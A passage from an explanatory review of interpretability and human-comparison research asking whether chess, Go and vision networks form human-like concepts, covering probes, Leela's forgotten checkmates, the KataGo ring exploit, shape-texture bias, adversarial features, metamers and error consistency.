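Othello-GPT had to infer the board, whereas AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, receives the chess position as input. The concepts of interest in AlphaZero are therefore higher-level ones, such as king safety or the value of a queen. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They defined each concept as a function that calculates a number from a position. Some of these functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation rules people had written, and the researchers programmed 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Using positions from 100,000 human games,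 they trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

Probes trained on the raw position or on an untrained network generally did poorly, so the later successes reflect what the network had learned. Many concepts became much easier to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The weights that worked best settled near the piece values that beginners learn.

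Some of this agreement follows from the rules of chess, which include check, so any strong player has to detect it. But the rules don't specify how many pawns a rook is worth, so the piece values are better evidence that people and AlphaZero independently arrived at similar concepts. The probes show only that the information is present. All the test positions also came from games between people, and AlphaZero might represent positions from its own games differently.

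A probe can also fail to match its label for reasons other than a difference in concepts. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search will find them. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network probably has to anticipate some captures. The two programs may give a queen the same value but divide the calculation differently between search and evaluation.

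### Concepts that fade in later layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts: control of the centre, central pawn play, pawn advances on each side of the board, open lines, and knights on squares from which pawns can't easily drive them away. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 their accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

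They also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. According to the abstract, accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 per cent when probes trained on ordinary chess had to classify these positions. In the detailed results, however, the drop is less than 10 percentage points for 14 of the 18 combinations of concept and probe. The average is 7.6 points and the largest is 11.7. Measured as a fraction of the original accuracy, the drop reaches 10 per cent in only 10 of the 18, and the largest is about 15 per cent. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few positions. If a probe recognises a concept in 75 per cent of 40 positions, the standard error is about seven points.

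A probe can fail in Chess960 even if the network's concept is intact. For example, if most strong knights in ordinary positions stand behind a particular arrangement of pawns, the probe may learn to detect the pawns and then miss strong knights in positions without that arrangement. The network's own play also falls from grandmaster level to closer to amateur level in Chess960, which is separate evidence that something doesn't carry over. But weak play doesn't show which concept is at fault, or whether the concepts are the problem at all.

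The fall across layers is larger and harder to dismiss, but it has at least three possible explanations. The network may be replacing human concepts with different ones, as Lomasov and colleagues believe. It may be keeping them in a form that the probes can't read, as happened with black and white in Othello. Or it may be discarding them after use, since a network no longer needs to represent a knight's strength separately once it has factored that into its assessment of a move. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlphaZero and suggested that the later layers were choosing moves or computing features that weren't on the researchers' list of concepts.

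Lomasov and colleagues' own probes show that low accuracy can be misleading. Two of them used activations at a single point in the network's input, while the third, a small neural network, used activations at every point. The third could in principle have copied the rule learned by one of the simpler probes, but it scored about 12 to 17 points lower on ordinary chess. The activations clearly contained the information, but the third probe failed to learn how to extract it, so its low score reflects the probe and its small training set. To show that the later layers use alien concepts, researchers would need to identify at least one such concept and show that it affects the network's moves.

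### What Leela computes before it moves

Later studies have come closer to this by tracing how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by AlphaZero's method, selects a move. A chess engine normally combines a network with a search through possible sequences of moves. These studies mainly examined the network, which can play well without the search.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) sent the activations from each layer of the chess network Leela directly to the part of the network that selects a move. This showed which move Leela would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later layers favoured checks, and the final output was a winning knight sacrifice. A human player would recognise these as increasingly sophisticated ideas.

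In other puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that met the same criteria and that Leela solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97 per cent of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

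In 2024, Erik Jenner and others found that Leela looks ahead within the network. When they disturbed the activations for a square that would matter two moves later, Leela's preference for the right move fell sharply. Sandmann and colleagues got similar results in the forgotten puzzles, so a failure to look ahead probably didn't cause the forgetting. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela preferred a quiet move in 68 per cent. Sandmann's team also measured how each layer weighted human concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the last layers increasingly favoured safety. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had forgotten.

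This weighs against the idea that late layers generally stop using human concepts. It doesn't directly contradict Lomasov and colleagues, who studied a different network, but in Leela a description in terms of safety and aggression fits the late layers and makes it possible to change their decisions. The result also shows that a network can have a concept without acting on it, since anyone who judged Leela by its final move would wrongly conclude that it had missed the checkmate.

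Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, started from the features of the chess network Leela and looked for human descriptions of them. They replaced parts of Leela with components that imitate them but use only a few features at a time. They then wrote a chess rule to describe a feature and measured the rule's precision (how often the rule is true when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule is true).

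| Human description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that one's own pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat by the opposing queen to give mate next move | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as one's own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

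Features for simple facts about pieces match human categories almost perfectly. Features for more complicated concepts often have high precision but low recall, so they cover only some of the cases a person would group together. Lin and colleagues attribute this to splitting, in which several features divide up one human category. If they are right, the human concept may still exist as a combination of features, but the network sorts positions more finely than chess vocabulary does. The examples in the table come from a selection of interpretable features, so they don't show how much of the network people can describe. In a blind comparison, three chess players rated the new features much more consistent than the network's original units, with scores of up to 4.15 out of 5 compared with 2.05.

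Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which White could give checkmate with the queen. Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the lower probability for checkmate to features that put too much weight on a pawn's defensive role. This overweighting resembles the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found.

A study of Maia-3, a network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, also hints that networks may group chess ideas differently from people. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network itself, and measured which layers most affected its moves. For forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once, the important computation moved 0.88 layers deeper when the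 forking piece was a knight, but only 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper when it was a pawn, bishop or rook. Litman suggests that the network organises its concepts by piece and not by type of move, whereas chess books treat the fork as one idea. This is weak evidence about concepts, because the network might need different amounts of processing to recognise the same thing for a knight, which jumps, and a rook, which slides.

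### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Most of these studies look for human concepts in a network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead searched for concepts that AlphaZero might have and people might lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, and assumed that AlphaZero represents it as a direction *v* in its activations. To find such directions, they used the search that AlphaZero performs before moving. It produces a preferred continuation and many worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred continuation. With *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ for the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse continuations, the search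 looks for the *v* with the smallest total of absolute values such that

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

If the plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total small tends to set most of the numbers in *v* to zero, so the concept involves few activations. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck on a solution that is only better than those near it. An all-zero *v* would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the search needs a further requirement, such as a minimum difference between the two sides.

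For example, suppose a network has two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the better continuation, and (1, 2) and then (3, 1.5) along the worse one. The first activation is higher in the better continuation at both steps, by 2 and then by 1. The second is lower at one step and higher at the other. If the two sides must differ by at least 1, the smallest solution is *v* = (1, 0), which gives the second activation no weight. Real searches used thousands of activations and compared the preferred continuation with several worse ones.

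Many directions found this way would be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if this version improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

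To test whether the concepts were new to people, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. The test measures what people know only indirectly, since a direction can be more prominent in AlphaZero's games just because AlphaZero reaches different kinds of position.

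Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's answers to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The first version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
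|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24, out of about 52 puzzles each time. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The published version reports the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error across concepts of less than about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven, so the evidence that it wasn't due to luck in the choice of puzzles is much weaker than the published figures imply. Four people are also a tiny sample, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

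A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's answers, or after studying answers that illustrated unrelated concepts. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions might teach a grandmaster to distrust the obvious move, which would raise their score even if they learned no particular concept from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think top players are less susceptible because they already look for unusual ideas.

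The scores also treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so they measure agreement with AlphaZero. Its moves are usually excellent, but it sometimes gives one move a much higher probability than another that is equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and examined a well-known opening position where experts consider two replies about equal. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85 per cent. In such a position, a grandmaster could be marked wrong without having made a mistake. The scores could also miss real learning, since the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another.

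The puzzles give some idea of what the grandmasters may have learned. In one, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which later allowed a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

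Everything in these plans has a human name, including the weakened king, the sacrifice and the gain in space. The grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined these ideas and when it ignored a familiar principle. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn strong expectations about which concepts matter in a given position, and that AlphaZero doesn't have the same expectations. They also admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The study therefore supports the view that AlphaZero and human players share many concepts but combine them somewhat differently. It provides little evidence about concepts that are harder to teach, because the filters kept only those that a network could learn from examples.

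### A blind spot in Go

Chess networks mostly encode the same basic facts about a position that people recognize, but in Go, researchers found a case where very strong programs got such a fact wrong. Go players place stones on a grid, and a connected group stays on the board only while it touches an empty point. Judging whether a group can be captured is one of the first skills a beginner learns. By the early 2020s, programs that had learned by self-play were far stronger than any professional.

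Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won most of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then gradually encircled the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People can see the danger fairly easily, and a good amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Other Go programs had the same weakness.

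One conjecture is that these networks evaluate a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, this would give a reasonable estimate of how many empty points the group touches. In a ring, the information could travel round and lead the network to count the same points again. Whatever the cause, self-play rarely produces such rings, so training did little to correct the error.

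Developers later added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, and researchers tried a different type of network and repeated training against new attackers. The original attack became much less effective, but new attackers trained against the improved programs could still beat them, sometimes with variations on the ring. The training seems to have corrected particular cases without giving the programs the general human idea of a surrounded group. A program with that idea would probably need only a modest number of examples to handle every kind of ring.

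For almost any position from an ordinary game, KataGo's estimate of which groups were safe would have matched a strong player's, and where they differed, KataGo's would usually have been right. That was good reason to trust its moves in ordinary games, but it did not show that the program computed safety by anything equivalent to the human rule. A probe trained on the network's activations in ordinary games to detect safe groups might not have revealed the difference either, because the human labels would have matched the network's own estimate in nearly every example. The probe could have scored very well while reading an estimate that failed on ring-shaped groups.

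## Vision models compared with human observers

The rules of Go determine whether a player can capture a group of stones, so KataGo was clearly wrong about the rings, but no comparable rule determines which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers therefore study how a vision model sorts images by comparing it with people, usually by giving both the same pictures. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and networks trained to name the object in each one.

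The best of these networks match people's accuracy, but they may not rely on the same clues. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the cat's outline, its fur and the sofa it is lying on all suggest the same answer, so a network could succeed by using any of them. To find out which clues a network uses, experimenters need pictures in which the clues suggest different answers.

### Shape against texture

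In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which one object had the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in an image.) They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to produce 1,280 images. Four networks had correctly classified every original object and texture on its own. People saw each combined image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

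When a person's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For the four networks, the figure ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent, with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered pictures. The new network's figure was 81 per cent, so the preference for texture depends heavily on the training data and isn't built into the architecture.

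Texture is a good guide to what an ordinary photograph shows. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same design on stylised versions of the pictures, the figure was 10 per cent.

Several later papers question the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the score as the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. The score ignores all other answers, so a network that names the shape in 10 images, the texture in another 10 and something else in the remaining 80 gets the same score as one that names the shape in 50 and the texture in 50. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that texture takes up more of each image than shape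 does, and that the textures also contain colour and fragments of outline. Choosing between icons may also encourage people who are unsure to go by shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test measures which cue prevails when shape and texture conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

These criticisms leave the size of the gap between people and networks uncertain. They weaken the retraining result less, because one ResNet-50 scored 22 per cent and another scored 81 per cent on the same images with the same scoring method.

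Even if a network does prefer texture, that wouldn't show it lacks the human concept of a cat. One birdwatcher may identify species by song and another by plumage. If a hidden loudspeaker played a robin's song next to a wren, they would disagree about the bird, though both know what robins and wrens are. A network's intermediate layers can also retain information about shape when its final answer follows texture, much as the middle layers of Leela, a chess network, sometimes contained a checkmate that it didn't play.

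### Predictive patterns that people don't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a change too faint for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks making such errors were often responding to patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had attributed the errors to noise that the networks had memorised from their training data.

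"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, with an average of zero across images. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.8 for one feature and an adversary can lower it by 0.1, while for another it is 0.2 and an adversary can lower it by 0.5. Both features help to classify ordinary images, but only the first is robustly useful. Training that rewards accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using the second.

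To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. In one version they chose the new classes at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "cat". They changed each picture's pixels slightly until a standard network classified it as the new class, and then gave it that label. To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

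| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. In the random version, the alterations also shift the robust features a little towards the new label, an effect Gabriel Goh measured, and a network can get some accuracy from that. The fixed rule guards against this because a network that learned the visible appearance of dogs from that training set would call real dogs cats, and would score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the faint patterns carry real information about the classes.

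Different networks also pick up similar patterns. Among five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. When models agree, they may therefore be relying on patterns people don't see.

Buckner asks whether these patterns belong to the objects or to the method of looking at them. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light is, but the lens creates it, and it isn't part of the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when cycling through one forest in bright sun, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly even though it wasn't a feature of the forest. But many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. These contrasts are real and matter to the birds.

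He suggests two ways to tell the cases apart. The first is to check whether a pattern turns up under many different methods of analysis. The second is to change the pattern and see whether anything else changes, which it would not if the pattern were an artefact. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) in effect carried out the first test, using four ways of training networks. Robust features were as useful as natural ones under all four. Non-robust features taken from networks trained on labels were largely useless to networks that learn from images without labels. This is some evidence that non-robust features are artefacts of one kind of training. It is not decisive, because a network trained without labels would be unlikely to keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them, even if the pattern were real.

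The boundary of what people can see is also not sharp. Buckner describes experiments in which people guessed more often than chance which labels networks had given to nonsense images. In another study, altered pictures misled people who had little time to look.

### Images that only one observer can tell apart

Adversarial examples exploit distinctions that a model draws and people don't. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same, so a model's metamers can reveal distinctions that only people draw. People have metamers too, such as different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because human colour vision relies on only three types of receptor.

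To make a model metamer, researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activations in one layer match those for a photograph. Because every later layer receives its input from that one, the model cannot distinguish the two images. If a person sees a dog in the photograph and static in the metamer, the model has discarded information that people use to recognise the dog. Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that people could not recognise metamers from the late layers of many networks. Other networks usually failed to recognise them too, which suggests that some of what each network ignores is particular to that network. Metamers from networks trained on adversarial examples were easier for people to recognise.

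That method finds what a model ignores and then checks it against people, whereas *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) searches for human metamers directly. The researchers changed a photograph in directions based on a network's activations, using each participant's answers to adjust the size of the change until they found the smallest one that person could notice. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones. The researchers conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the level of simple patterns than at the level of objects. This result is tentative because they tested only three directions in each of three layers of one network.

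Metamers give unusually clear evidence about ontology because they reveal a distinction that one observer does not make. But they are very strange images, and a model that classifies static as a dog might still categorize every real photograph much as people do.

### Shared mistakes on distorted images

Blur, noise and low contrast make recognition harder for people and models alike, and produce enough mistakes to compare. Two observers who are both usually right will agree often just by chance. If one is right on a fraction *p* of the images and the other on a fraction *q*, chance agreement is

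*c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Error consistency, written κ, is the actual agreement minus *c*, divided by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If two people are each right on 80 per cent of the images, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of people typically score about 0.39, so even human observers share only some of their errors.

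In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human answers to pictures under 65 combinations of distortion and severity. Settings for different distortions, such as blur and noise, have no common scale, so they ranked the conditions by how much each lowered people's accuracy. They dropped the most extreme group of conditions, where people were guessing. They also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer, which κ does not take into account.

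Averaged over these conditions, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another, though models trained on both images and text came closest. When the distortion was moderate, convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. When it was severe, the transformers' errors were more humanlike, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and some kinds of noise. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that texture and shape both survive a mild distortion, so observers who rely on different cues can still fail on the same images.

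Human results also depend on how people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images that they saw for either 0.08 seconds or as long as they liked, sometimes with the question shown first. These conditions changed accuracy by up to 24 percentage points and changed which models shared people's errors, so a claim that a model sees like a person is incomplete without a description of how the people were tested. Of 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, roughly half gave no human baseline, and very few described how long people had looked.

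### Important regions and monkey neurons

Other comparisons examine which parts of a picture an answer depends on. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts they thought mattered for recognising the object. Researchers can make a similar map for a network by calculating how strongly its decision responds to a small change in each pixel. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the best-matching network explained about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

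The best-matching network had been trained on adversarial examples, and this training also improved the metamers. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, since such training discourages networks from relying on patterns that tiny changes can reverse.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar turning point when comparing networks with the brain. In these comparisons, researchers record neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while the animal looks at pictures. For each layer of a network, they fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses, test it on new pictures, and keep the layer that predicts best. Predictions improved as networks approached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. In a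 second set of recordings, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019.

Newer networks differ from older ones in size, design and training data as well as accuracy, so the trend doesn't show that accuracy itself makes a network less like a brain. Linsley and colleagues found no design choice that explained the differences among the more accurate networks. Even a good fit would be limited evidence that a network works like a brain, because the linear formula, like a probe, may rely on information that the network doesn't use.

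The decline can be reversed with a method called Harmonization, which rewards a network during training for matching the human importance maps as well as for naming the object. Better maps are expected, since the training rewards them directly. The networks also predicted the activity of monkey neurons better and responded to adversarial attacks more as people do, which is more informative because neither was part of the training.

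### Similarity judgements and the choice of training

Researchers can also use an odd-one-out task to study which things people think belong together. A participant sees three objects, such as a crab, a lobster and a hammer, and picks the one that fits least. From millions of these choices, researchers can work out dimensions that predict them, such as how animal-like, food-like or tool-like an object is.

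In a study published in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to a language model and to a model that accepts images. They derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. People could make sense of these dimensions, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. This is some of the most direct evidence that models sort everyday objects as people do. However, the dimensions summarise the models' answers and do not show how the models arrive at them. Both models had also learned from vast amounts of human writing about these kinds of objects.

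Also in 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues derived dimensions from an image classifier's activations. Many were interpretable, but the network gave more weight to visual properties, while people gave more to meaning. Because the classifier had learned only from labelled pictures, this difference suggests that exposure to human language explains some of the agreement Du and colleagues found.

In work published in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements to train vision models. They fitted one model to people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate similarity judgements for a much larger set of images, and trained other models on those. The retrained models agreed better with people about both broad categories and finer distinctions, and they performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image. As with Harmonization, a modest amount of human data made a network much more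 similar to people, so the differences in earlier models aren't unavoidable in neural networks.

Chang Ortega and colleagues asked whether the goal of training has a similar effect even without human judgements. A discriminative model learns how probable each label *y* is for a given image *x*. A generative model learns how probable the image itself is. Earlier comparisons had often favoured generative models, but those models also differed in architecture, size and training data. Simply blurring the images that go into a discriminative model reproduces part of their advantage. Chang Ortega and colleagues used a network that can do both jobs at once, based on the identity

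log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*),

and trained 11 versions with different weights on the two terms.

Some generative training improved the match with people on all six human benchmarks, and a mixture of generative and category training always matched best. The best generative share was about 0.3 for importance maps, about 0.8 for predicting how people's answers divide on ambiguous pictures, and 0.5 to 0.6 for the other four. In tests of shape against texture, the best mixtures followed shape nearly 70 per cent of the time. The purely generative version did poorly on tasks about categories, as expected, since it had no training in them. Because the best mixture differed between tasks, there may be no single most humanlike network.

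### Features that people can understand

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could identify features inside six vision transformers. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions marked, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words.

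On a scale where chance is 50, the median score for clicking was 86 for a network trained on ImageNet labels and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of similar size, which had learned from much broader data without such labels. People felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, one of these four, but its features had the lowest score, which suggests that an impression that a model's features make sense is a poor substitute for a test.

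Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the models performed visual tasks. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Two other properties correlated significantly with the scores. People understood features better in models whose features responded to compact regions of an image, and in models that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Agreeing with people about fine visual detail or attending to the same regions of an image made no clear difference.

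A feature that people can't name might still be part of a familiar concept, since a sparse autoencoder can split one human category into several features, as seemed to happen in Leela. The lower scores show that foundation models are harder for people to interpret, a practical problem for anyone who wants to question them, but the scores are only indirect evidence of alien concepts.

### High accuracy and inconsistent perception

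Most of these studies used models that only process images. The current leading systems answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, and they nearly always answer simple questions correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how reliably they do so. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family differ in surface details but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times and estimated from the results how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times out of four.

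| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable, since succeeding 16 times is harder than succeeding once. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get only about 70 per cent of families entirely right, so its errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

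Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Models that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong or missing answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions together. Someone testing only those three would have concluded that nearly all the models had mastered the skill.

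These failures don't necessarily mean that the models use different categories from ours. More than half of the counting errors were near misses. A model that reports six mugs when there are seven has probably divided the scene into mugs, as a person would, and overlooked one. KataGo's error about rings was more revealing because it followed from how the program judged safety. When two observers give different answers to the same picture, they must differ somewhere, and well-chosen pictures can show which cues make the difference. But the answers alone often can't show whether the observers have different categories, use different evidence for the same categories, or differ in how sharply they see.

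The exam also doesn't show that people are more accurate. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and single human raters answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so the human figure for 16 tries is unknown. People and models differed most clearly in which questions they found hard. Across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

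*GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether models can combine local cues into an overall figure, and found similarly uneven results. On 60 matched items, three models scored between 18 and 30 per cent, while the two people who took the same form scored 67 per cent. Over the whole test, people averaged 89 per cent on one family of items and the best model scored 18, but on another family the best model scored 88 per cent and people averaged 71. An average score would have hidden both gaps, though their exact sizes are uncertain because only seven people took part in total.

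## Measuring similarity between internal representations

Answers alone often can't show whether two observers divide a picture in the same way, so many researchers compare internal states directly. Laakso and Cottrell did this for small networks by correlating the distances between hidden states in one network with the corresponding distances in another. Researchers now apply similar measures to models with billions of parameters, and some have concluded that large models are converging on a single representation of the world. These measures all score representational similarity, the degree to which two systems place the same inputs in the same relations to one another, but they differ in which relations they count.

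### Two scores that can disagree

Suppose two models each represent a picture by a single number, and give these values to five pictures:

| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 20 | 3 |
| Truck | 21 | 4 |
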